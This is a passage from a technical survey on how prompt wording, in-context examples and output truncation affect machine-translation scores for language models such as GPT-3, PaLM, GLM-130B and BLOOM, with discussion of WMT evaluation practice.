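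Brown and colleagues had found a similar dip on a different task, predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with fifteen. The passages were in a fill-in-the-blank format when there were examples, and the team guessed that the models needed several to recognize the pattern. In both accounts, a single example is an ambiguous signal. A dip is evidence against the idea that each example is a small lesson, but it doesn't rule the idea out, since people also draw wrong conclusions from single examples.

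### The task location argument

Reynolds and McDonell concluded that demonstrations in such cases serve for "task location". On this view, a trained model can already do a great many tasks, and the prompt picks one of them. For translation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Translating French requires a large vocabulary and the grammar of two languages.
2. A few dozen sentence pairs contain very little of either.
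3. So the model must already have nearly all the knowledge it uses before it gets the prompt.
4. The scores nevertheless rise sharply when the prompt includes sentence pairs.
5. A well-written prompt with no pairs raises the scores about as much.
6. So the pairs mainly tell the model which task is wanted.

The first three steps are hard to dispute for French. The example French–English pair in the GPT-3 appendix describes the growth stages of male and female insect larvae in a series of ponds, so it would provide little of the vocabulary needed to translate a newspaper article.

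The other steps don't establish the conclusion without the fifth. Even if 64 pairs can't teach French, they might teach something else that BLEU rewards, such as how literally to translate, which spelling to use, or how to punctuate quotations. An experienced translator would also do better after reading a page or two of a client's earlier translations, despite already knowing what the job was. The fifth step is meant to rule this out by showing that the improvement occurs without any examples to learn from.

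Reynolds and McDonell also had some direct evidence of what went wrong. Failures under OpenAI's zero-shot prompt were often "catastrophic", meaning the model did not attempt a translation. It added another French sentence, or printed blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. A similar problem later appeared in tests of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that output in the wrong language was one of two major faults without demonstrations, and that it became much less of a problem as more demonstrations were added.

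This suggests a test, which Reynolds and McDonell proposed but didn't carry out. If demonstrations only locate the task, then once the catastrophic failures are removed, the scores with 0 and with 64 demonstrations should be nearly the same. (They expected one demonstration to remain worse, because of the leaking.) A rough calculation shows how many failures the argument needs. Suppose a share *f* of the outputs are about as long as proper translations but match nothing in the reference. Each of BLEU's n-gram precisions then shrinks by the factor 1 − *f*, and so does their geometric mean:

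$$\text{BLEU}_{\text{all}} = (1-f)\cdot \text{BLEU}_{\text{attempted}}$$

If the published 64-shot score of 38.3 is what Curie reaches when it always attempts a translation, the published zero-shot score of 22.4 would require about 42% of the outputs to be failures. That seems possible, given what Reynolds and McDonell describe. The colon prompt's 33.3 would require about 13%, which is harder to believe of a prompt they recommended because it leaves little room for anything except a translation. If that prompt's true failure rate was much lower, some of the benefit of 64 examples must have come from better translations.

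### How well the table supports it

The published 64-shot scores are the main difficulty for the fifth step. Curie scored 38.3 and Babbage 36.4, which are 4.9 and 9.9 points higher than the best scores Reynolds and McDonell obtained with their own prompts. On the published figures, a good zero-shot prompt recovers much, but not all, of the improvement.

Even among the reruns, Babbage is weaker evidence than Curie. On Babbage, the colon prompt without examples scores 23.5, below the 25.1 that OpenAI's format scores with ten examples. The master translator prompt, also zero-shot, scores 26.5, which beats OpenAI's format by 1.4 points, compared with 5.4 on Curie.

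It is uncertain how much weight the published scores deserve, because the reruns don't reproduce them. With one demonstration, Curie scored 24.1 in the rerun against 31.4 in the paper, and Babbage 21.8 against 31.6. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that OpenAI had changed its interface or had used settings they didn't know about. A simpler decoding method than beam search could account for part of the shortfall. The cause may have lowered the new prompts' scores too, in which case the colon prompt would have come closer to 38.3 under OpenAI's original conditions. It may just as well have affected only OpenAI's format, and we can't determine which from the table.

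The inferred sizes don't matter much here. If Curie was really the model with 6.7 billion parameters, the published score to compare it with is 36.4, which is still above 33.4. Comparisons between rerun rows for the same model don't depend on its size.

Reynolds and McDonell may also have chosen their prompts using the same sentences they scored them on. When a task had separate development data, Brown and colleagues tried a few numbers of demonstrations on that data and ran only the best on the test set. Reynolds and McDonell don't explain how they chose their two prompts, and they mention no development set. If they tried many wordings on the test sentences and kept the best, the reported scores are somewhat too high. But the test set has about 3,000 sentences, so this selection would probably add a point or two, and the colon prompt scored 14.6 points higher than the rerun of OpenAI's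 zero-shot prompt.

*Cedille* (2022), an independent paper that introduced a French language model, reports zero-shot scores for OpenAI's models using almost the same layout, with the labels "French phrase:" and "English phrase:". From French to English, Curie scored 27.2 and Babbage 24.6. Curie's score is well above OpenAI's zero-shot prompt in either version, but 6 points below what Reynolds and McDonell got from a prompt that differs by little more than the word "phrase". The improvement therefore seems real, but its exact size seems sensitive to small changes in the setup.

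The same test gave quite different results for English to French, which Reynolds and McDonell left out. Babbage scored 3.2 and Curie 13.5, and smaller models often just repeated the context. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model on the interface, scored 20.4. Brown and colleagues had reported 25.2 or 31.3, depending on the tokenizer, for the largest model with their question-and-answer prompt. So the colon layout may work well for translating into English but less well than OpenAI's prompt for translating out of it. Reynolds and McDonell said that small format changes also helped with most of the other tasks where GPT-3's zero-shot scores were worst, particularly question answering, but they gave no figures.

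Even allowing for all of these doubts, OpenAI's zero-shot prompt greatly understated how well Curie could translate French to English without examples. The gap was 14.6 points if the rerun is the baseline and 10.9 if the published score is. The table is inconclusive on whether examples do more than signal the task, because Reynolds and McDonell couldn't rerun the one result that suggests they teach translation.

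### Examples that contain nothing new

*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) ran a cleaner test of whether examples teach French by giving GPT-3 its own zero-shot translations as demonstrations. These pairs contained the model's mistakes and no French it didn't already know, so they couldn't teach it any. The scores still rose, from 25.5 to 31.8 for French to English and from 26.2 to 30.0 for English to French. Four smaller models also improved, one of them from 8.1 to 21.8 for French to English.

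None of that improvement can come from new vocabulary or grammar, so it is better evidence for task location than anything in Reynolds and McDonell's table. Correct human translations could still help further. Brown and colleagues report 41.4 with 64 real pairs, almost ten points higher than 31.8, although the two experiments differ in more than the source of the examples.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports a similar experiment on classification, where the model chooses from a short list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered the scores only slightly. It mattered more that the demonstrations had the right format, the right kind of input text and the right set of possible labels. The paper agrees with Reynolds and McDonell on this, but notes that the disagreement is partly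 about what "learning" means. If it includes adjusting to the format and the kind of text in the prompt, then the models were learning.

The result doesn't apply directly to translation, because a random label is still one of the permitted answers, whereas a random English sentence is not a translation of anything. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chitale and colleagues, which found that the quality of the target-language side of the demonstrations matters a great deal. Task location could still explain this finding. A clumsy translation signals "translate into English" as clearly as a good one does, but a model trained to continue text may also match the quality of that text, so clumsy examples could signal that clumsy translations are wanted. The master translator prompt relies on the same effect to get good translations. Task location can explain nearly any result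 about example quality in this way, which makes it hard to test.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Later studies mostly try to measure both effects instead of asking which account is correct. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition, where the demonstrations reveal a task that the model can already do, from task learning, where the model picks up a new relation between inputs and labels. For example, if the prompt labels good reviews "7" and bad ones "3", the model can't have learned in training which number means what. In classification tests on GPT-3 and two other families of models, recognition alone gave respectable scores, but it didn't improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared as the models grew, and it kept improving with more demonstrations.

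Task location explains the rise from 31.4 to 38.3 between 1 and 64 examples less well than it explains the other GPT-3 results. If translation behaves like classification, the first example and the new template would account for most of the recognition, and the later rise would be some sort of learning, perhaps of style and conventions. That is speculative, because Pan and colleagues didn't test translation, and 64 examples might also be better than one at preventing the leak that Reynolds and McDonell described.

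The balance between the two abilities can also shift during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities compete during training, and that models with stronger competition made worse use of demonstrations. They also combined two small models to draw on both abilities, and the combination outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters. A finding about one model at one point in its training may therefore not hold for another model or at another point.

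*Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (2025) still uses the older description of demonstrations, as a means for models to "learn new tasks". *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey from September 2026, distinguishes three things a demonstration might help a model do: choose a familiar task, combine familiar parts, or work out an unfamiliar rule. It cites evidence for the first and the last. In its proposed tests, a robot that has practised putting objects into a left bin and a right bin might need a demonstration only to know which bin to use. If its training had included no rule like sorting objects into slots by size, a demonstration of that task would have to convey the rule itself.

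The third premise of the task location argument, which is about what the training text contained, was easy to accept because French was familiar to GPT-3. The premise is weaker for languages with less training text. When a model has been trained on hardly any text in a language, a page or two of sentence pairs may well contain words it could not have learned from its training text.

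## How wording and examples change the score

To get a translation from a base model, an evaluator has to write a prompt whose most probable continuation is a translation. The prompt therefore has to identify the two languages and show where the translation begins and ends.

The plain layout with "English:" and "German:" specifies the translation task in few words. The names give the language pair, and the colon after "German" marks where the German text starts. The line break after the English sentence suggests that each text fills one line, so the translation should end at the next line break. Without the labels, the prompt is only an English sentence, and its most probable continuation is another English sentence.

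Examples in the prompt can also show the model which language to write in and how long the text should be, as when five English lines, each followed by its German translation, come before a sixth English line. An evaluator can therefore make up for a poor template by adding examples.

### Six templates for PaLM

Vilar and colleagues tested this trade-off on PaLM, translating English to German with six templates and up to ten randomly chosen examples. The table gives the BLEURT scores, each the median of five runs:

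| Template | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German names ("Englisch:", "Deutsch:") | 72.6 | 70.8 | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| English names under the header "Translate following sentences:" | 72.4 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| English names ("English:", "German:") | 63.9 | 69.1 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| Codes ("en:", "de:") | 59.0 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Request ("Translate … from English into German:") | 36.9 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
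| No labels | 3.2 | 38.5 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 74.1 |

With no examples, the scores range from 3.2 to 72.6. With ten, they range from 73.7 to 74.4. If the permitted procedures *E* are the 30 combinations in the table, the best score is 74.4, and subtracting any other score from it gives the elicitation gap:

| Template | Gap with 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German names | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
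| English names with header | 2.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| English names | 10.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Codes | 15.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Request | 37.5 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| No labels | 71.2 | 35.9 | 14.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

An evaluator who tried only the prompt without labels or examples would conclude that PaLM can't translate into German at all. With ten unlabelled sentence pairs as examples, the same template scores 74.1, level with three of the labelled templates. The template phrased as a request looks most like something a person would write, but without examples it scores about half as much as the template with German names.

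The table also helps answer a question the GPT-3 results left open: whether examples do more than signal the task. When the labels are the languages' English names, ten examples add 10.5 points. Changing the two labels to German adds 8.7 points without any examples, and ten examples then add only 1.5 more. For this language pair, a better template could convey most of what the examples seemed to contribute. The remaining gain may still matter, since the best system at WMT 2021 beat PaLM by only 2.1 BLEURT points in this direction.

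Adding a single example lowered the scores of the two best zero-shot templates by 1.8 and 3.3 points, and neither score recovered fully until the prompt had five examples. Reynolds and McDonell saw the same kind of drop on GPT-3.

The gap is 0.8 with English names and five examples, the combination used for most of PaLM's results. Vilar and colleagues saw little further benefit from ten examples, and longer prompts risk exceeding the model's maximum input length. Drawing different examples changed the overall score by at most half a BLEURT point, but it affected individual sentences much more. When they compared two draws on 1,000 sentences, the scores of 516 differed by more than one point.

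It is uncertain why German labels work so much better than English ones, but one possible reason is that they resemble text PaLM saw in training. Briakou, Cherry and Foster used this idea to draw new zero-shot prompts from patterns in PaLM's training data, which improved its translations. Only someone with access to the training data can search for prompts that way. Gonen and colleagues (2024), cited in later work on translation prompts, found that prompts tend to work better when the model gives their text a high probability, which an evaluator can check without seeing the training data.

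### GLM-130B and the missing source label

Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*, ran a similar comparison on GLM-130B, a base model with 130 billion parameters trained on Chinese and English text. They translated in all six directions between English, German and Chinese, using small test sets of 100 sentences. They scored the output with the 2020 version of COMET, on which bad translations can score far below zero. These are the zero-shot averages for templates written in English:

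| Template | On one line | With a line break |
|---|---|---|
| English: [sentence] German: | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| [sentence] German: | −88.6 | −85.4 |
| English: [sentence] Translate to German: | 20.8 | 16.7 |
| [sentence] Translate to German: | −87.6 | −68.8 |
| English: [sentence] Translate from English to German: | −27.1 | −6.9 |
| [sentence] Translate from English to German: | −113.8 | −89.2 |

The last template states the task in full and scores worst. The rows come in pairs that differ only in whether the name of the source language comes before the sentence. Adding that name raises the one-line scores by 87 to 127 points, even in the last pair, where the instruction already names the source language.

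The label probably helps because it makes the prompt look like a two-part entry whose second part is missing. An unlabelled sentence followed by "Translate from English to German:" looks more like the end of one exercise and the start of another, with a new sentence to translate coming after the colon. Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows that the label matters but doesn't establish why.

German labels worked best for PaLM but poorly for GLM-130B, probably because German was not one of GLM-130B's main training languages. Writing the first template in German lowered GLM-130B's one-line score from 38.8 to −26.2. Testing GLM-130B with PaLM's best template would therefore have badly understated its translation ability. A Chinese version of the first template scored 14.8 on average but beat the English version when the target language was Chinese.

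Zhang and colleagues then added 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples, drawing 100 random sets of each size. More examples gave better translations on average, but quality varied so much between sets that five examples could beat twenty. One example was often worse than none, and in some translation directions it was worse even on average.

On their full test sets, however, one example was clearly better than none. The average COMET score rose from 33.9 to 48.3 on Wikipedia text and from 18.0 to 30.7 on news. For those tests, the team excluded examples shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 100. They had found that longer examples tend to work better, so this filtering may account for some of the difference. A large improvement in a few of the six translation directions can also raise the average.

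Translation into Chinese improved a lot with examples. Without them, GLM-130B tended to write traditional Chinese characters mixed with garbled ones, while the reference translations used simplified characters. Examples in simplified characters fixed this. Part of the low zero-shot score therefore came from the prompt, which specified "Chinese" but not the script.

### Cleaner examples

So far the examples have mostly served to show what kind of text should come next. Their quality can matter too. Vilar and colleagues compared three pools of examples. The largest was the WMT training data, with 55 million sentence pairs for English and Chinese, much of it collected automatically from websites. A smaller pool came from old WMT test sets, which professionals had translated. They put together the last one by hand from bilingual magazine and newspaper articles, and it contained 170 paragraphs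 for Chinese. Professional translators then rated the output with MQM (lower is better). For English to Chinese, the results were:

| System | MQM | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, similar examples from the training data | 5.06 | 60.7 | 28.5 |
| PaLM, random examples from the training data | 4.35 | 62.2 | 28.6 |
| PaLM, random paragraphs from the articles | 3.70 | 63.9 | 29.6 |
| PaLM, random examples from old test sets | 3.24 | 64.1 | 29.2 |
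| Google Translate | 3.23 | 65.0 | 36.2 |
| Best WMT 2021 system | 2.47 | 66.6 | 36.9 |

Taking the examples from the old test sets instead of the training data cut the error score by a quarter, from 4.35 to 3.24, with the same model, template and number of examples. PaLM was more than a point worse than Google Translate with random examples from the training data, but practically level with it when the examples came from the old test sets. Both stayed well behind the best WMT system.

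BLEU rose by only 0.6 points. In the other three directions that the translators rated, BLEU fell slightly while the translations improved. For German to English, for example, the error score fell from 2.38 to 1.92 and BLEU from 38.3 to 38.0. An evaluator who chose the examples by BLEU would have had no reason to prefer the cleaner pool.

Besides being clean, the old test sets had the advantage of being news texts, like the sentences in the test. Vilar and colleagues had also kept only pairs whose target side was the original text, hoping for more natural output. The magazine articles help separate these factors, because less than half of that pool was news. For German, they worked about as well as the old test sets, which supports the conclusion that quality mattered more than subject. The evidence from Chinese is weaker, because the articles' error score for Chinese to English, 3.89, wasn't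 significantly better than the 3.95 for random training data. For French, the uncleaned training data gave the best BLEURT scores by a small margin, but the French test set dates from 2014 and nobody rated those translations by hand.

GLM-130B also gave mixed results. On Wikipedia text, its COMET score averaged 48.3 with one random example from a high-quality pool and 38.9 with one from a low-quality pool. On news text, it averaged 30.7 with either pool.

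Example pairs that aren't translations of each other can make a model translate worse. Zhang and colleagues gave GLM-130B prompts that paired random source sentences with random target sentences. The prompts had the right languages and layout, but the model's output got worse, and adding more pairs made it worse still. The random labels in the film-review experiments did not have this effect. Pairs that GLM-130B had translated itself did help, especially when it translated real target-language sentences back into the source language. These pairs contained mistakes, but the two sentences in each were still related in meaning.

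### Why similar examples could make things worse

Choosing examples that resemble the sentence to be translated can make translations worse, even though such examples may contain useful vocabulary and show the right style. For a sentence about football, the prompt might include five translated sentences about football. Vilar and colleagues selected similar examples by converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finding the nearest neighbours among the source sentences in the pool. In the training data for English to Chinese, this raised the error score from 4.35 to 5.06.

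The problem came from misaligned pairs, in which the target sentence translates a different source sentence. These are common in text scraped from the web. The search used only the source sentences, so it could return a pair whose source was a perfect match on football but whose target was about something else.

Random selection also picks up misaligned pairs, but rarely five at once. If 10% of the pool were misaligned, five independent draws would all be bad about once in 100,000 prompts. Retrieved examples aren't independent. Vilar and colleagues looked through some of them and noticed that when one was misaligned, the others tended to be poor too, perhaps because alignment errors cluster in particular documents or topics. In the extreme case, where a topic's pairs are either all good or all bad, 10% of the prompts would contain only bad examples. From five such examples, a model can learn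 to write a German sentence on roughly the same topic, and PaLM did invent content in a case like this. In another case, the retrieved football sentences had correct translations, and PaLM did better with them than with random examples.

This explanation rests on an informal look at selected outputs, but the scores support it. If it is correct, retrieval should do no harm when the pool is clean. With the old test sets as the pool, retrieved and random examples both scored 74.8 BLEURT for English to German, and 75.8 and 75.9 respectively for German to English. Retrieval didn't help there either, possibly because a pool of about 12,000 pairs seldom contains a close match.

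For English to German with the large pool, the evidence is unclear. The paper reports two different BLEURT scores for random selection, 71.8 and 73.7, and retrieval's score of 73.0 falls between them. The human ratings were almost the same, at 1.90 and 1.93. Retrieval can also work with a different method. Vilar and colleagues mention that Agrawal and colleagues (2022) achieved significant gains by matching words and choosing examples that differed from one another, although they judged the results mainly by BLEU.

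Another way to avoid bad examples is to find one good example and use it for every sentence. Vilar and colleagues tried each paragraph pair from the magazine articles as the prompt, measured how probable it made a separate set of good translations, and kept the best pair for each direction. In every direction except Chinese to English, that pair did at least as well as the average of five random runs. They chose the pairs without looking at the test sentences, so the result doesn't come from fitting the prompt to the test.

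### Wording and instruction-tuned models

PaLM and GLM-130B were base models from 2022, and their results are now mostly of historical interest. An instruction-tuned model needs less help from the template to recognize a request, so the huge differences between zero-shot templates should shrink. The limited research on newer models suggests that these differences have shrunk, although wording still affects scores.

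Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, tested six instruction-tuned models on three language pairs. Two were commercial, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The team took four zero-shot prompts from systems that had competed at WMT in 2024:

- a layout with the headings "### Instruction:", "### Input:" and "### Response:"
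- a request for a very literal translation with no explanations
- "Translate this from English to German:", followed by the sentence with the two language labels
- "Translate the following text from English to German.", followed by the sentence

They found large differences between these prompts, and the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. GPT-4o-mini tended to do well with the headings, while the other models often copied parts of that prompt into their output, which lowered their scores. The last prompt worked best for the open models EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5, but it led Gemini to produce more off-target output, meaning text in the wrong language. The two bare labels that Vilar and colleagues had used for PaLM gave reasonable results, but not the best.

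Schmidtová and colleagues then added mistakes to the prompts but left the language names and the sentence to be translated unchanged. Some mistakes imitated spelling errors ("Tranzlate dhiss from English to German"), and others imitated the phrasing of beginners or people in a hurry. Spelling errors lowered scores the most, while clumsy phrasing had little effect and occasionally raised them. In most cases, the choice among the four original prompts affected scores more than the mistakes did.

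When the scores fell, the translations themselves had often changed very little. The models followed instructions less well and wrote more text around the translation, such as an introduction or an explanation of the wording. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, because its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. COMET may also give a high score to a good Russian translation when the prompt asked for Ukrainian, so comparing prompts by COMET alone can hide the fact that a prompt often produces the wrong language.

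The team also tried prompts with so many random errors that people could hardly read them, such as "Reaajaky fgo trormm English ttk German::". The models often still produced valid translations. The source sentence and the names of the two languages remained readable, which is about as much information as the best English template for GLM-130B contained. Instruction-tuned models apparently need very little else to recognize the task.

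Schmidtová and colleagues infer from their experiment that if a model fails at a task with a handful of prompts, further work on the prompt is unlikely to help. The experiment offers only limited support for this. It shows that models that can translate will often do so even with a terrible prompt, but it doesn't show that models that fail with a few prompts would also fail with others. In their own results, some models did badly with one reasonable prompt and well with another.

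All six models are now old, and most were small even at the time. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) had a more recent model, GPT-5.2, translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese. They wrote four kinds of prompt, each in Spanish, English and Chinese. One only stated the task, one also gave the model the role of an expert translator, and one described where the text had appeared. The fourth combined the role and the context in a short translation brief.

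The language of the prompt hardly mattered. Average BLEU scores ranged from 47.6 to 48.4, and the human ratings didn't differ significantly. The content of the prompt did make a difference, but BLEU and the human raters ranked the prompts in opposite orders at both ends:

| Prompt | BLEU (higher is better) | Human rating (10 is perfect) | Major style errors per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 48.8 | 7.84 | 2.0 |
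| With context | 48.4 | 8.30 | 1.3 |
| With role | 48.3 | 8.35 | 0.9 |
| Full brief | 46.6 | 8.66 | 0.5 |

Lai and Li attribute the reversal to the use of a single reference translation. A brief can lead to a style that suits Chinese newspaper readers better but shares fewer words with that reference. The elicitation gap of the task-only prompt is therefore zero when measured in BLEU but 0.82 points on the human scale. Whether a prompt understates a model's ability can depend on what the evaluator counts as a good translation.

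The task-only prompt produced no errors of meaning, while the other three produced three mistranslations each over twelve outputs. Almost all the improvement was in style, mainly in awkward phrasing, which fell from 38 errors to 19 with the full brief. The number of unidiomatic expressions stayed at about 40 with every prompt.

The exact ratings are not very reliable because they cover only four articles, each appearing three times for every kind of prompt. Lai and Li also cite a study by He (2024) in which ChatGPT did worse with a translation brief than with a basic prompt. Together, these studies suggest that an instruction-tuned model will usually translate between well-supported languages given any sensibly worded prompt, but that the wording still affects the style and any text the model adds around the translation.

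### One prompt for every model at WMT

The organisers of WMT's 2025 competition gave all language models the same prompt, although the best prompt may vary from model to model. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected translations from models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. They used a zero-shot prompt, with instructions that came with the test set, and set the temperature to zero. The prompt asked for a whole document at once. If the model couldn't keep the paragraph breaks, the script sent the document again one paragraph at a time.

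They warn that this setup may be unfair to models such as Tower and EuroLLM, whose developers tuned them for particular translation instructions. They mark those models in the results as a caution, but the marks can't show how many places a model may have lost.

In the notation from earlier, a model's score under the shared prompt *e₀* is its ability minus its elicitation gap. For two models, this gives

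$$S(M_1,e_0)-S(M_2,e_0)=\big[A_E(M_1)-A_E(M_2)\big]-\big[G_E(M_1,e_0)-G_E(M_2,e_0)\big].$$

If a shared prompt lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, the difference between the scores is still right, even though both scores are too low. If it lowers the better model's score more, that model's lead shrinks, and the order reverses when the extra loss is larger than the difference in ability. A shared prompt is therefore most likely to mislead when the models are close in ability or when one of them needs an unusual format.

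The 2025 competition happens to include a comparison that gives an idea of the size of this effect. A team called IRB-MT used Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, without any further training, but with its own prompts and some extra reasoning. The organisers ran Gemma 3 of the same size with the shared prompt. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, placed every system on a scale where 1 is the best and the number of systems is the worst, based on automatic metrics:

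| Direction | Gemma 3 with the shared prompt | IRB-MT | Systems between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 13.4 | 12.6 | 2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11.7 | 10.8 | 3 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 12.3 | 11.4 | 3, and one tied with IRB-MT |

The team's procedure gained less than one point on a scale of more than 30, but that was enough to pass two or three other systems in the crowded middle of the table. Wording accounts for at most part of the gain, because IRB-MT also added reasoning. The gain in Czech is also uncertain, because the two language models used as judges slightly preferred the output from the shared prompt. A difference this small wouldn't move a weak model to the top, but it does mean that readers shouldn't take the order of adjacent systems very seriously.

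The effect could be larger for the marked models. In English-to-Czech translation, the 72-billion-parameter version of Tower scored 12.9, worse than the 9-billion-parameter version's 11.4 (lower is better). A prompt poorly suited to the larger model could explain this, but so could differences in training. To find out, someone would have to rerun both models with the instructions their developers recommend.

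The models also worked under different conditions, even with the same prompt. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the texts as whole documents, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters translated only 27% this way and received the rest as separate paragraphs, without the surrounding text. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before answering, but the organisers switched reasoning off for Qwen3-235B because it caused errors when they collected the output. These differences are part of the elicitation procedure, and each can widen or narrow a model's gap.

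Organisers have good reasons to accept these drawbacks. A shared prompt takes little effort to prepare, anyone can repeat the test, and organisers can't favour a model by working harder on its prompt. The test also shows which model translates best for someone who sends the same ordinary request to each. Tuning a prompt for every model would give a better estimate of what each can do, but only if the organisers put equal effort into all of them, and equal effort is hard to define.

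For 2026, WMT (2026) announced a different approach, in which each text comes with its own instructions. These may specify a formal or informal tone, supply a glossary, or require the model to preserve a format such as HTML. Participants may ignore the instructions, but failing to follow them counts as a translation error. Kocmi (2026) explained in a message to the mailing list, *Re: Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites*, that the human raters would see the same instructions. He expected systems that can't take instructions to be able to compete as before.

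This change makes some instructions part of the task rather than just a way to elicit a translation. In 2025, the instruction was a means of getting a translation, and an evaluator could have replaced it with a better one. In 2026, a request for a formal tone is part of what the model has to translate, so leaving it out of the prompt changes the task. A model that translates every sentence accurately but in the wrong tone will lose points, and that loss is no longer a sign of a poor prompt. The wording around the instructions can still suit one model better than another. WMT also runs specialized tests from outside researchers, and WMT (2026) now lets them specify the prompts for their own tests.

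## Correct translations that score badly because of the surrounding output

When Schmidtová and colleagues put spelling mistakes into their prompts, the models often still translated correctly, but they wrote more text around the translation. Extra text lowers the score, as a mistranslation does. A model can also write in the wrong language, or put a good translation where the evaluator's program can't find it. To measure translation ability, evaluators have to separate these failures from bad translation.

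### What forty extra words do to BLEU

Suppose the reference is "She left the house early and missed the morning train", and the model outputs exactly those ten words. All four n-gram precisions are 1, so BLEU is 100. Now suppose the model goes on for another forty words about something else. The output then has 50 words, 49 word pairs, 48 runs of three words and 47 runs of four, and only those in the translation match the reference:

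$$\text{BLEU}=\left(\frac{10}{50}\cdot\frac{9}{49}\cdot\frac{8}{48}\cdot\frac{7}{47}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.17$$

On the 100-point scale, the score falls from 100 to 17. The brevity penalty doesn't apply to an output this long. Any extra words would lower the score, even a repeat of the correct translation, because the first ten words already get all the credit the reference allows.

chrF++ falls much less because it gives more weight to how much of the reference the output covers. In this example the coverage stays complete while precision drops to about a fifth, which gives a score of about 55. A very low BLEU score next to a moderate chrF++ score is therefore a hint that the output may contain surplus text.

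### Cutting off BLOOM's output

Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, measured how much of BLOOM's poor zero-shot performance came from overgeneration, which means continuing to write after translating the sentence. BLOOM is a base model trained on 46 languages. They tried seven prompts on news text from WMT 2014 and used one of them, "French: [sentence] = English:", to compare results on WMT 2014, FLORES, and DiaBLa, a collection of informal written dialogues between English and French speakers who communicated through machine translation.

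In one output, BLOOM correctly translated a French sentence about a Wi-Fi doorbell into English. It then wrote an equals sign, the label "Spanish:" and a Spanish version, and went on to German and Italian. This is reasonable behaviour for a model trained to continue text, because a page that gives a sentence in two languages may well give it in others too.

Bawden and Yvon wrote a rule that keeps only the first translation. It deletes everything after a line break, or after an equals sign followed by a label and a colon. They then rescored the same outputs with BLEU:

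| Test set and direction | No examples, full output | No examples, cut | One example, full output | One example, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, French to English | 15.5 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 38.2 |
| WMT, Hindi to English | 12.1 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| WMT, English to Hindi | 6.8 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| FLORES, French to English | 2.7 | 40.3 | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| FLORES, Hindi to English | 3.4 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
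| FLORES, English to Hindi | 1.3 | 7.7 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| DiaBLa, French to English | 0.8 | 22.9 | 12.1 | 41.4 |

(The FLORES rows use a version of BLEU with a different tokenizer, so they aren't comparable with the others.)

On Hindi-to-English translation in FLORES, the truncation rule raised BLOOM's zero-shot score from 3.4 to 30.2. If the deleted text matched nothing in the references, the full outputs must have been about nine times as long as the translations they contained. Adding an example to the prompt raised the score to 35.1 without truncation. The rule can't add knowledge of Hindi, yet it produced about 85% of the improvement that the example did.

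These results are also relevant to Reynolds and McDonell's proposed test for GPT-3, comparing zero-shot and few-shot scores after excluding outputs that weren't attempts at translation. Bawden and Yvon removed surplus text rather than whole outputs. After that, zero-shot and few-shot scores were nearly equal on WMT (37.2 and 38.2 from French, 24.3 and 25.0 from Hindi) but still far apart on DiaBLa.

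The rule may have missed some of the extra text. In another output that Bawden and Yvon print, BLOOM translates two French sentences about tigers correctly and then continues in French with facts about where tigers live and how fast they run. As printed, the continuation contains no line break or equals sign, so the rule would not remove it.

One example was often not enough to stop overgeneration on DiaBLa, where the uncut French-to-English score was only 12.1. This was partly because the examples' translation directions were random, so a French-to-English prompt could contain an English-to-French example. When the example was the previous line of the dialogue, matching its direction to the task raised the uncut score from 8.6 to 20.7. After cutting, the two scores were close, at 42.1 and 41.2, so the example's direction mostly affected whether BLOOM stopped.

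Unsuitable examples can also make the translation itself worse. From Bengali to English, a French–Arabic example scored 8.4 before the extra output was cut and 28.0 after, compared with 29.9 for a Bengali–English example. Overgeneration seems to explain nearly all of the drop in this score, but the COMET scores after cutting still show a large difference in quality, with 0.322 for the French–Arabic example and 0.444 for the Bengali–English one.

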